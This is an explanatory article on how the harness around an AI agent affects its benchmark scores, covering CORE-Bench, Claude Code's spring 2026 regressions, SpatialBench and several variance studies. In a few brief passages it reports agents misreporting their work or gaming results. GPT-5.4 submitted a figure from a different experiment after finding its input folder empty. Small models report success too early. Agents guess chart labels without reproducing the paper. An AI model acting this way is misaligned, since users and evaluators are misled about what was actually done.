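*CoTrace* (2026) compares imitation with reinforcement learning on a 9-billion-parameter model. Before training, the model solved 34.7% of 300 GitHub issues in mini-swe-agent. After imitation, it solved 24.7% there but 35.0% in the harness it had trained with, and the number of runs that ended without a proposed repair dropped from 155 to 64. After reinforcement learning, it solved 36.7% in mini-swe-agent and 41.0% in the harness it had trained with. *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) reports that, on machine-learning tasks in an unfamiliar harness, 17.7% of the imitation-trained model's submissions were valid, compared with 83.9% after reinforcement learning. *Nemotron-Cascade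 2* (2026) found that reinforcement learning without an agent harness improved a model's repairs when it worked in one.

The models that most companies rent are far larger than these and are trained heavily with reinforcement learning, so the effect is probably milder than in the worst cases here. Ronacher's observation suggests that it has not gone away, though. It can also vary between models from the same company. Roo Code's *GPT-5 Codex Works Best When You Strip Your Harness Down* quotes OpenAI's Brian Fioca as saying that Codex works better in other companies' harnesses once they remove almost all their own tools, and adds that GPT-5 handles varied tools without the same loss.

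Developers can make a model less dependent on one harness by training it in several. Laguna's makers added 1.3 billion tokens of runs from outside harnesses and saw better results in their internal tests. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that training in varied harnesses improves the abilities a model needs when its harness changes. *Harness-S* (2026) trained a model with several related harnesses, and the model's gains carried over to Claude Code and another outside harness, but its results still depended on which harness ran it.

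A customer may first notice this problem when its own gain from a new model is smaller than the supplier's published gain. In such cases, according to *Codex Models in Third-Party Harnesses* (Vaughan, 2026), the model may write edits in a format that the harness doesn't accept, and it may stall, loop or explain too much.

### Faults in the harness: Claude Code in spring 2026

A harness can also have a bug or a badly chosen setting. On 23 April 2026, Anthropic explained why Claude Code, its coding agent, had become worse for many users since early March. It had found three causes, all in the software around the models. Two related products that share some of this software were also affected. The API, which other companies' applications use to call the same models, was not.

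| Change | In effect | Models | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Shorter waits |
| Bug that repeatedly deleted earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster return to idle sessions |
| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | Less wordy output |

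Anthropic lowered the default effort because Opus 4.6 occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The company's evals showed slightly lower intelligence at medium effort but much shorter waits on most tasks, and Anthropic judged the tradeoff worthwhile. Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices reminding them that they could raise the setting, but most stayed on the default, and the company reversed the change after more complaints.

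Anthropic deleted more of its model's reasoning than it intended. A model's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, so the reason for each edit is available on later turns. Anthropic also caches recent prompts, which makes the next call cheaper. After an hour without activity, the cached copy has expired and the system has to process the whole conversation again, so Anthropic decided to shorten the conversation at that point by deleting old reasoning. The deletion should have happened once, when the user came back, but a bug repeated it on every later turn until the session ended. The conversation still included the model's past actions but not most of the reasons for them, and users described the model as forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also meant that later prompts no longer matched the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually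 fast.

This was the bug that Code Review missed. Human reviewers, several kinds of automated test and the company's own staff, who use Claude Code every day, also missed it. It appeared only in sessions idle for more than an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside Anthropic. One of them changed how the program displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. A stronger model could not have recovered the deleted text, though it might have reconstructed some of its earlier reasoning from the code.

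Opus 4.7 tends to write at length, which according to Anthropic makes it smarter on hard problems but also uses more tokens. On 16 April, the day it released the model, Anthropic added an instruction to the prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of testing had shown no loss. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evals, removing lines from the prompt to measure each one's effect. One eval showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. Anyone who switched to Opus 4.7 that week therefore also got a worse prompt, which could have hidden part of the upgrade's benefit.

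To users, the three faults looked like one long decline. By Anthropic's dates, only the lower effort and the deleted reasoning were ever active together, though InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) calls the changes overlapping. Symptoms varied with when people used Claude Code and which features they relied on. Fortune (2026) reported cancelled subscriptions and quoted a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD who called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it found them hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and neither its evals nor its staff's daily use reproduced the problems.

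Willison concluded that the models themselves were not the cause. Anthropic's account supports this, since it describes changes to the software around the models but none to the models themselves, although outsiders cannot verify it. Complaints alone could not have identified the cause, because users had reported a similar decline in August and early September 2025 that had a different one. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced that earlier decline to bugs in the infrastructure that runs the models, which a customer could not have fixed by changing a harness.

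## Can a different harness reveal a gain that the first one hid?

If a harness is hiding a new model's advantage over the old one, the advantage should appear when both models run in a different harness. Researchers at Princeton University found such a case in late 2025, on a benchmark in which AI agents repeat published scientific work.

### Why every model ran in the same harness

CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code and data. The papers come from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. At the hardest of its three levels, *CORE-Bench Hard*, the agent has to install all the software the code depends on, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as which group in a figure has the highest median. This level has 45 tasks. Research code often needs old versions of other software that conflict with one another, and many early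 agents never finished the installation.

The Princeton team ran this benchmark as part of a leaderboard that covers nine benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) explain in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that earlier results were hard to compare because each group had chosen its own harnesses. Only two of the nine benchmarks already had results for four or more of the leaderboard's models in the same harness. The team therefore chose standard harnesses for each benchmark and ran every model in them.

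For CORE-Bench, the main harness was CORE-Agent, which uses an open-source library from Hugging Face and adds instructions for reproducing papers. A shared harness is a sensible way to compare models if it suits them about equally well, as the team had assumed it would.

### The gain that CORE-Agent missed

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 and scored 42.2% in CORE-Agent, lower than the 51.1% its predecessor, Opus 4.1, had scored. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, then ran the new model in Claude Code and got 77.8%. The Princeton team spent three days checking Carlini's results and confirmed them in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Carlini had also run three older models in Claude Code, so the leaderboard's pages for *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* have all the scores needed to rebuild the invented table about the coding assistant with real data.

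| | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 | Gain from the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 |
| Claude Code | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 |
| Gain from Claude Code | −8.9 | +35.6 | **+44.4** |

In the older harness, the upgrade appeared to lose four of the 45 tasks, while in Claude Code it gained 16. The difference between the two, called the model-harness interaction, is 20 tasks, or 44.4 percentage points (44.5 when adding the rounded figures).

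The loss of four tasks probably means little, because Opus 4.1 itself dropped from 51.1% to 42.2% in CORE-Agent when the team let it reason for up to 4,096 tokens. Opus 4.5 scored 42.2% with or without that reasoning. The safest reading is that CORE-Agent showed no gain. The team's general-purpose harness, which it uses across several benchmarks, didn't show one either. Opus 4.1 scored 35.6% there, and the page for *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists Opus 4.5 at 33.3%.

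Each of these scores comes from a single run, because repeated runs were too expensive for the team. A rough calculation that treats the tasks as independent puts the interaction's margin of error at about 28 points either way. The true figure could be anywhere from 17 to 72 points, a wide range but well above zero.

The Sonnet models, Anthropic's cheaper line, show a different pattern.

| | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gain from the new model |
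|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 28.9% | 37.8% | +8.9 |
| Claude Code | 46.7% | 62.2% | +15.6 |
| Gain from Claude Code | +17.8 | +24.4 | **+6.7** |

CORE-Agent did show an improvement from this upgrade, and a slightly larger one with reasoning switched on, from 33.3% to 44.4%. The gains under the two harnesses differ by only three tasks, far too few to distinguish from rerun noise. So on the same benchmark, CORE-Agent showed none of the gain from one upgrade but most of the gain from another.

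A company with a research assistant built on CORE-Agent would have had good reason to keep its old model, because switching to Opus 4.5 would have lowered the score on its usual test. It would also have missed a saving. On the leaderboard, the full test with Opus 4.5 cost $169 in CORE-Agent and $87 in Claude Code, before any discount for cached prompts.

### How much came from the grading

Carlini also found that the benchmark had been marking correct answers as wrong. The team corrected the grading by hand and deleted a task that had become impossible because the web address for its dataset had stopped working. The score in Claude Code then rose from 77.8% to 95.5%, or 42 of 44 tasks.

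The most instructive fault was in the way the benchmark decided whether a number was close enough. Some research code gives slightly different results each time, so the team had run every task three times and accepted any answer inside a 95% prediction interval:

accepted range = mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*n*)

Here *n* is the number of runs, *s* is their standard deviation and *t* is a constant that depends on *n*. The more the results vary between runs, the wider the range of accepted answers. With three runs, the range extends about five standard deviations either side of the mean, so if the runs gave 80, 81 and 82, the benchmark would accept anything from about 76 to 86. But if the code gives exactly the same result every time, *s* is zero and the range shrinks to a single value. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that answered 96.12 and lost the mark because the benchmark required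 96.124991...

Other tasks were ambiguous, and the benchmark rejected valid interpretations of them. Anthropic also mentions tasks with random elements that no agent could reproduce exactly.

The score rose by about 53 points, from 42.2% to 95.5%. The change of harness came first and added 35.6 points, two-thirds of the gain, and the grading corrections added the other 17.7. Anthropic presents this as a lesson about grading and mentions the "less constrained scaffold" in half a sentence, so a reader could easily think the grading corrections contributed more.

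The split would be different if the corrections had come first. The team corrected the marks for the Claude Code run, but the leaderboard still lists the CORE-Agent run at its original 42.2%. Some answers marked wrong in that run may also have been right. If corrections had marked eight more tasks correct, the score would have been about 61%, and if they had changed none, it would have stayed near 42%. With correct grading throughout, switching to Claude Code probably added between 34 and 53 points.

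Bad grading can hide the gain from an upgrade, much as a bad harness can. When the team created the benchmark, the best agents scored about 20%, and most runs failed long before producing an answer that the grader could wrongly reject. The grading faults began to lower scores substantially only when a model was good enough to finish the work, so the newer model lost the most marks.

The benchmark also had faults in the other direction. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of the best agents' runs and found errors in 15 of the original 45 tasks. Seven had grading errors, four were unsolvable, three had unclear or faulty questions, and one had the lowest value on an axis stored as the answer to a question about the highest. In 20 tasks, four of which also had errors, an agent could get the right answer without reproducing the paper.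 For example, it could guess the label of the blue line in a plot from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. The 95.5% is therefore a fair count of right answers but may overstate how many papers Opus 4.5 reproduced.

### Which part of Claude Code made the difference?

Nobody has established which difference between Claude Code and CORE-Agent explains the gain. The two harnesses have different prompts, tools and control loops, and Carlini's test changed all three at once. To isolate a cause, someone would have to add Claude Code's features to CORE-Agent one at a time and rerun the benchmark after each.

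The Princeton team offered two explanations but tested neither. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which had helped weaker models, may hinder a stronger one. Either would explain why Opus 4.5 benefited especially from Claude Code. The first doesn't easily explain why Sonnet 4, a model from the previous generation, also did much better in Claude Code.

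Later results cast doubt on both. Nadgir and colleagues removed or repaired the faulty tasks, added ten new ones and tested newer models on the resulting 39 tasks.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent | 82.1% | 100% | 51.3% |
| OpenCode, an open-source harness | 82.1% | 82.1% | 84.6% |
| The maker's own harness (Claude Code or Codex CLI) | 89.7% | 92.3% | 94.9% |

Opus 4.5 now scored 82.1% in CORE-Agent, 7.6 points (three tasks) below its score in Claude Code. The gap had been 35.6 points. Better grading and different tasks must explain part of that change, but the published scores don't show how much. The harness or its settings may also have changed in the months between.

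Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent. If CORE-Agent's instructions hampered strong models, or if Claude models had come to depend on Claude Code, Opus 4.6 should have been affected at least as much as Opus 4.5 was. CORE-Agent had hidden the gain from the previous upgrade, but the upgrade from 4.5 to 4.6 raised the score by 17.9 points there, compared with 2.6 in Claude Code and none in OpenCode.

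The comparison isn't quite fair to Claude Code. Opus 4.5 had solved 35 of the 39 tasks there, so Opus 4.6 could have gained at most four. Claude Code also had a limit of 45 minutes per task, while CORE-Agent had five hours. Five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts, and in one of them Opus 4.6 had already computed the right value when time ran out. The reasoning settings also differed, since both models ran without extended reasoning in CORE-Agent but only Opus 4.5 had it in OpenCode.

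The run records show some of what a harness changes. In several tasks the answer appeared in a chart, and the agent could either look at a picture of the chart or read the value from the program's text output. Opus 4.5 got its answer from a picture in 3% of runs in Claude Code and 62% in CORE-Agent. Looking at the picture worked well after the paper's code had run properly, but agents also did it as a fallback when they gave up on the code, and then they were right only about half the time. Nadgir and colleagues attribute most of CORE-Agent's shortfall to these fallbacks. Agents in CORE-Agent were also less likely to repair a specific fault in the paper's code and more likely to rewrite the program from scratch. Across all harnesses, repairs succeeded 95% of the time and rewrites 68%. Part of that difference could arise because agents rewrite the programs that are hardest to repair, but it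 was about as large on the 26 tasks where some runs tried a repair and others a rewrite.

In one task, a defect in CORE-Agent made its links to the data files point to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 found the input folder empty, searched the web for the paper's published figures and submitted one from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 noticed that the links led to another run's folder and replaced them with working ones. Obstacles like this, which some models get around and others don't, may explain how one harness can produce both 51.3% and 100%. GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but solved each of them in at least one other harness.

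Equal scores can hide differences of this kind. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. The model solved six of them only in CORE-Agent and the other six only in OpenCode. An engineer who compared only the totals would have concluded that the harness made no difference.

### Do makers' harnesses favour their own models?

The Princeton team worried that models work better in a harness built by the company that made them, and that this would give AI companies a lasting advantage over customers and independent developers who build their own harnesses. The 2025 results can't settle this, because Carlini ran only Claude models in Claude Code. Opus 4.1 was one clear exception in those results because it did better in Princeton's harness than in Anthropic's, and Opus 4.6 later did the same.

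Recent models seem to gain little from running in their own developer's harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) found that Opus 5.5 scored about two points higher in Claude Code than in two other harnesses, a difference that was not statistically significant. A developer's harness may have a larger effect on other companies' models. *kw-bench* (2026) found that Claude Code passes PDF pages to the model as images, which suits Claude's vision but can put a different model at a disadvantage.

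An older model can also perform worse in newer versions of its maker's own harness. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate in version 0.122 of OpenAI's Codex CLI than in version 0.130. In the later version, the model ran two-thirds as many commands and wrote a quarter as much text. A company could lose that much accuracy through a routine software update without changing its model.

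### A second case, from spatial biology

In spatial biology, a specialist harness did better than the model maker's. *SpatialBench* (Workman, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 146 problems built from real analyses of spatial transcriptomics data, which record how active each gene is at different points in a slice of tissue. Each problem starts partway through an analysis. The agent has to carry out the next step on the actual data, and a program checks the answer. Workman and colleagues ran each problem three times, so their figures are more reliable than those from single runs.

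Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a simple baseline harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness made by LatchBio. The table breaks down these scores by type of task.

| Kind of task | Baseline | Claude Code | LatchBio | Gain, baseline to LatchBio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality control (discarding unreliable measurements) | 21.7% | 30.0% | 55.8% | +34.1 |
| Clustering (grouping similar cells) | 33.3% | 60.3% | 65.9% | +32.6 |
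| Differential expression (finding genes that are more active in one group) | 37.2% | 46.2% | 64.1% | +26.9 |
| Dimensionality reduction (condensing thousands of gene readings into a few numbers) | 51.1% | 62.2% | 75.6% | +24.5 |
| Cell typing (identifying kinds of cell) | 35.9% | 38.9% | 57.7% | +21.8 |
| Normalisation (making measurements comparable) | 61.9% | 52.4% | 73.8% | +11.9 |
| Spatial analysis (relating cells to their positions) | 52.9% | 66.7% | 57.4% | +4.5 |

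Workman and colleagues conclude that the better harnesses helped mainly with tasks that take many steps and a lot of programming, such as clustering. The results for Claude Code fit that conclusion, since it alone brought 27 of the 32.6 points gained in clustering. The results for LatchBio's harness fit less well. The largest gain of all was in quality control, and about three-quarters of it appeared only in LatchBio's harness. Quality control requires specialist knowledge, such as how few genes a healthy cell can show under a particular technology. A general coding harness may help with the programming, while a specialist one adds knowledge of the field. However, the figures for single kinds of task are uncertain. Normalisation has only seven problems, and its margins are too wide to tell the three scores apart.

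All four authors work at LatchBio, so the company wrote the test, built the winning harness and reported the result. They also recommend using the benchmark to guide agent development. If LatchBio's engineers did so, their harness may suit these 146 problems better than it would suit a laboratory's own data. Claude Code's ten-point lead over the baseline doesn't raise the same concern, because LatchBio had no stake in it.

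Workman and colleagues also ran the cheaper Sonnet 4.5 in two of the harnesses. It scored 28.3% in the baseline and 45.1% in Claude Code. Choosing Opus over Sonnet was worth about ten points in the baseline harness but only three in Claude Code, an interaction of −7 points. This is within the margin of error, but its direction is opposite to that of the CORE-Bench result for Opus. If the effect is real, Claude Code made up for some of the weaker model's shortcomings, and a laboratory that moved to the better harness would have had less reason to pay for the stronger model.

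## How much do scores depend on the harness in controlled comparisons?

CORE-Bench attracted attention because the harness made such a large difference there, so it can't show how large the difference usually is. Researchers measure that by running several models in several harnesses on the same tasks. A number of these studies came out in 2026, and their headline results seem to conflict. In one, scores varied nearly eight times as much between harnesses as between models. In another, changing the harness altered no more results than rerunning the same harness.

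### Splitting the variation into four parts

In their study of medical agents, Wang and colleagues treat the score from one run through a set of tasks as a sum of five terms:

*y* = *μ* + *α* + *β* + *γ* + *ε*

Here *μ* is the overall mean, *α* the model effect, *β* the harness effect and *γ* the interaction for that pair of model and harness. The term *ε* is rerun noise, the difference between this run's score and the average score over all runs of the same pair. To calculate the share of the variation due to each of *α*, *β*, *γ* and *ε*, the researchers square its values, add up the squares over all runs and divide by the total variation. If every model runs in every harness equally often, the four shares add up to 100%.

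For the invented coding assistant, the model effects were ±5.5 points, the harness effects ±10 and the residuals ±5. Squaring these and adding them over the four cells gives 121 for the model, 400 for the harness and 100 for the interaction, a total of 621. The harness therefore accounts for 64% of the variation, the model for 19% and the interaction for 16%. Squaring exaggerates the contrast, since the harness effect is less than twice the model effect but its share is more than three times as large. Each model-harness pair ran only once, so the interaction also includes any noise between runs.

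Wang and colleagues ran five open models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 tasks of four kinds: clinical calculations, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data, and working through hospital administration in a browser. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between model and harness for 12%, and reruns for 18%. These shares differed widely between kinds of task. With long patient histories, the harness accounted for 25%, or 40% together with the interaction. With data processing, where agents rarely succeeded, reruns accounted for 40% and the model for 36%.

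Much of the harness effect came from runs that ended without an answer. On the calculation and patient-history tasks, the share of runs that produced an answer differed between harnesses by up to 54 percentage points for the same model. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. One harness, ZeroClaw, reached the one-hour time limit in 50 of 96 calculation runs with a Qwen model, while Codex and Claude Code usually produced an answer.

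The researchers also built a small harness with parts that they could switch off one at a time, which gives a rare view of where an interaction comes from. When they removed the plan that the harness showed the model on every turn, GPT-OSS-120B went from completing 18% of the browser tasks to almost none. It gave up after a median of 63 turns instead of 176. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 44% with or without the plan. Qwen did depend on another part, the summaries of old turns. Without them its history overflowed in 67 of 72 browser runs, and its success rate fell by 39 points. (The researchers had set a low context limit so that the summaries would come into use. At the models' normal limits, harnesses summarised in only 2% to 5% of runs.)

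### Why the published shares disagree

The figure of nearly eight comes from Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*. They argue that on long tasks, among leading models of similar strength, the harness often matters at least as much as the model, a claim they call the Binding Constraint Thesis. Since a model relies on the harness for its context and memory, they infer that noticing an error and recovering from it are properties of the harness, which a better model can't supply. This is true of a harness that discards error messages, but most harnesses pass them back to the model, and recovery then depends on both the model and the harness.

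One experiment ran three models twice in each of three harnesses written for the purpose, on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness never retries a failed step or checks the work. The improved harness compresses the context and retries failed tool calls. The full harness also checks every step, detects loops and can return to an earlier state.

| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
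| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Moving from the minimal harness to the full one added 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within a harness moved the score by at most 5 points. The variance between harnesses was 7.8 times the variance between models, but the design made a high ratio likely because Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were close together on a leaderboard and built the harnesses to differ. They don't claim that the ratio holds elsewhere. They also count six cases in which two models swap places when the harness changes, but three of these depend on a lead of half a point, which is one task in one of the two runs.

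*Harness-Bench* tested ten models in seven harnesses that people actually use. The 274 tasks were general work, such as updating records and preparing reports, with partial credit for each finished part. For nine of the models, scores in the best and worst harness were 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose. In 261 runs that the researchers inspected, Qwen tried 69 times to call a tool that Goose doesn't have, nearly always one for reading files. Other models read the files through Goose's command line. Qwen's mistake occurred on only 33 tasks, so it explains at most part of the gap. In other runs, Qwen had the information it needed and made the main decisions, but never produced the files.

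*SciWorkBench* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 98 laboratory science tasks, and an AI judge marked their work against experts' criteria. Four models ran in both Claude Code and Codex.

| Model | Claude Code | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 47.0 | 32.9 | +14.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 40.8 | +6.6 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 32.0 | 37.6 | −5.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22.1 | 37.6 | −15.5 |

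Claude Code and Codex have the same average score, about 37, so neither harness is better in general. But replacing Gemini 3.5 Flash with GLM-5.3-Flash would raise the score by 25 points in Claude Code and lower it by 5 in Codex.

When the same formula is applied to all of these published scores, the shares depend on what researchers chose to compare. Only the medical study has enough runs to separate rerun noise from interaction, so the table combines the two.

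| Comparison | Model | Harness | Interaction and rerun noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical tasks, five models | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Code repair, three similar models | 3% | 88% | 9% |
| General work, ten models | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| General work, without Qwen | 71% | 11% | 17% |
| General work, without Qwen and Gemma | 31% | 28% | 41% |
| Laboratory science, four models | 47% | 0% | 53% |

The three rows for general work use the same harnesses and tasks but different sets of models. Leaving out Qwen, which did very badly in two harnesses, raises the model's share from 51% to 71%. Also leaving out Gemma-4-31B, the weakest remaining model, cuts it to 31%, because the other eight perform so similarly. Even then, about three-quarters of the harness share comes from Nanobot, which did worse than the other harnesses. Wang and colleagues' results also depend on which models are included. On the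 long patient histories, scores varied more between models than between harnesses when all five models were included, but less when only three were.

The share of variance in scores that comes from the harness therefore depends on which models and harnesses are compared. It is likely to be larger when a company is choosing between two leading models than when it is moving from a small open model to a leading one.

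The gain from a model upgrade can vary with the harness. In the *Harness-Bench* scores, moving from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro changes the result by anywhere from −2.4 points in OpenClaw to +4.0 in Nanobot, although with one run per model-harness pair, some of that spread must be noise. Moving from Qwen to GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the study, adds 6 points in OpenCode and 46 in Goose. A poor harness can therefore make an upgrade look bigger instead of hiding it, if it suits the old model much worse than the new one.

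### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

*Harness-Bench* ran each model only once per harness and task, as most such studies do. *What Does a Harness Buy?* points out that this is risky, citing an experiment in which the scores from ten runs of one unchanged agent on SWE-bench Verified differed by up to 6 points, as much as many published differences between harnesses.

The study therefore compares the effect of each change with that of a simple rerun. It ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness whose only tool is a command line, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. It then counted how many tasks flipped from pass to fail or from fail to pass. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun flipped a median of 13% of tasks. Changing the harness also flipped 13%, and changing the model flipped 26%. Changing the harness also involves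 rerunning the tasks, so by these medians the harness itself accounts for almost none of the flips.

The study found other signs that the harness mattered little. Agents edited almost the same files with a different harness as they did in a rerun with the same one. When only one harness solved a task in the first round, it was no more likely than chance to be the only one to solve it in the second. Four of the models also attempted a larger set of 445 tasks, where eight of the twelve differences between two harnesses were, with reasonable confidence, smaller than 5 points. Averaged over those four models, the scores for Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, although Claude Code sends about 20 times as much text in instructions and tool descriptions with every step.

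A single run could easily have given a different impression. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three harnesses scored within 0.2 points of each other on the larger set in the first round. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 3.4 points, which would have passed a standard significance test. Small test sets are even less reliable, and with 45 tasks the study could detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time.

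The study did find two large harness effects. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. In 34 runs, the model's response hit a length limit and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, didn't prompt it to continue. All but one of those runs failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks.

That second effect matters for anyone upgrading, because the study tested both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and its maker's replacement for it, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The table shows how many of the 45 hard tasks each model solved, averaged over repeated runs.

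| Harness | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 22 | 23.5 | +1.5 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 22 | 20.5 | −1.5 |
| OpenCode | 19 | 27 | +8 |

On its hardest tasks, a team using Claude Code or mini-SWE-agent would have seen no benefit from the new model, while a team using OpenCode would have gained 18 percentage points, or 8 of the 45 tasks. No rerun changed the number of these tasks solved by more than three, so the OpenCode gain is probably real, even though the old model ran only once in that harness. The effect is similar to the CORE-Bench result but smaller, although the study's main conclusion is that harnesses rarely matter.

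The harness is unlikely to explain the small gain from another upgrade in the same study, from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. In three runs with Claude Code, Opus 5 solved 36, 35 and 35 of the hard tasks, and Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36. Opus 5.5 solved 37 and 38 with the other two harnesses, so neither showed a gain that was missing with Claude Code.

Harnesses with similar scores can still fail in different ways. Vats and Golev's *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) compared three harnesses and found that agents in Goose mostly failed in their reasoning, those in OpenHands failed to verify their work or ran out of turns, and those in OpenCode idled until time ran out. These patterns recurred with both models tested, although most differences in score were too small to distinguish from zero.

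The harnesses differed more in cost than in score. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest. Claude Code succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts with that model and OpenCode in 36, but the cost per solved task was 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

Some published harness effects actually come from faults in the adapter, the code that passes benchmark tasks to the harness and collects its work. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a comparison of five harnesses in which one scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. Inside a company, however, the adapter is part of the harness in the broad sense, and a fault in it would hold back an application as much as a bad prompt would.

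### Do strong models need a special harness?

In most of these comparisons, the models whose scores drop when the harness changes are the weaker ones. *Harness-Bench* finds that models with higher average scores vary less between harnesses, with a rank correlation of −0.76 across ten models, or −0.67 without Qwen.

micjm (2026), in *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, found a similar pattern in data from Ramp, a business-software company. Ramp had run coding models both in their makers' harnesses and in a generic one with only a command line. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 lost 0.4 points in the generic harness and Opus 5.5 gained 3.4, while GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra each lost 9.8. Over 13 models, a higher score on a general intelligence index went with a smaller loss (*p* = 0.051). The index explains about 30% of the differences, which leaves a lot to other causes. Muse Wonder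 scores 41 on it and lost 0.8 points, while GPT-6.1 Terra scores 42 and lost 9.8.

Model size also seems to matter among models from the same company. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI's Codex with Terminus-2, another harness with only a command line.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 4.2 |
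| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 12.4 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 14.7 |

Moving from nano to the full model adds 13 points in Terminus-2 but fewer than 3 in Codex. As in the spatial-biology comparison of Opus and Sonnet, the stronger model has a smaller advantage in the better harness, probably because Codex handles work that the full model can do without help but the smaller models can't. The harness mattered even more for the older GPT-5, which scored 25 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2.

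Models small enough for a laptop depend on the harness most. *Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a harness for models of one to nine billion parameters that doesn't accept a task as finished until it has checked the files. A two-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma scored 0.821 in it and 0.271 in the best of three other harnesses. In the other three, the model scored zero in 31 of 54 runs and stopped within two minutes in all but one, although it had at least 90 minutes. Wang and Huang wrote both the harness and the tasks, so the gap may be larger than an outsider would find. However, on tasks they hadn't used to design the harness, switching off most of the completion checks lowered the score by 0.152, which supports their explanation that small models give up early and report success too soon.

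A strong model's score can depend very little on the harness. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the researchers removed Claude Code's file-editing tools, then its command line, and then replaced Claude Code with a version a year older. Each time, the number of hard problems Opus 5 solved was within one of its usual total.

Even a strong model's results can still depend on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average score in *Harness-Bench*, and that average varies little between harnesses, but the share of tasks it finished completely ranged from 23% to 32%. *Harness-Bench* also tested the benefit of choosing a separate harness for each model, using one set of tasks to make the choice and another to measure the effect. Average scores changed by no more than 0.14 points, while the share of fully finished tasks rose by about 2.6 percentage points. Matching harnesses to models would therefore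 help a little if a company needs every part of a report to be right, but not if it can use a partly finished one.

### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Engineers who build agents often say that scores depend on the harness. Osmani writes in *Agent Harness Engineering* that most of the leverage is in the harness, and that engineers are too quick to blame the model and wait for the next version.

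When models differ greatly in strength, the choice of model affects scores more than the harness does. SWE-bench's organisers run a separate leaderboard on which every model uses the mini-SWE-agent harness, so that they can compare the models themselves. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, which also uses mini-SWE-agent, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 13 to 15 of the 45 hard tasks and Opus 5.5 solved 37. For any one model, changing the harness made a difference of under seven tasks. In *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark that the study cites, scores varied by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed.

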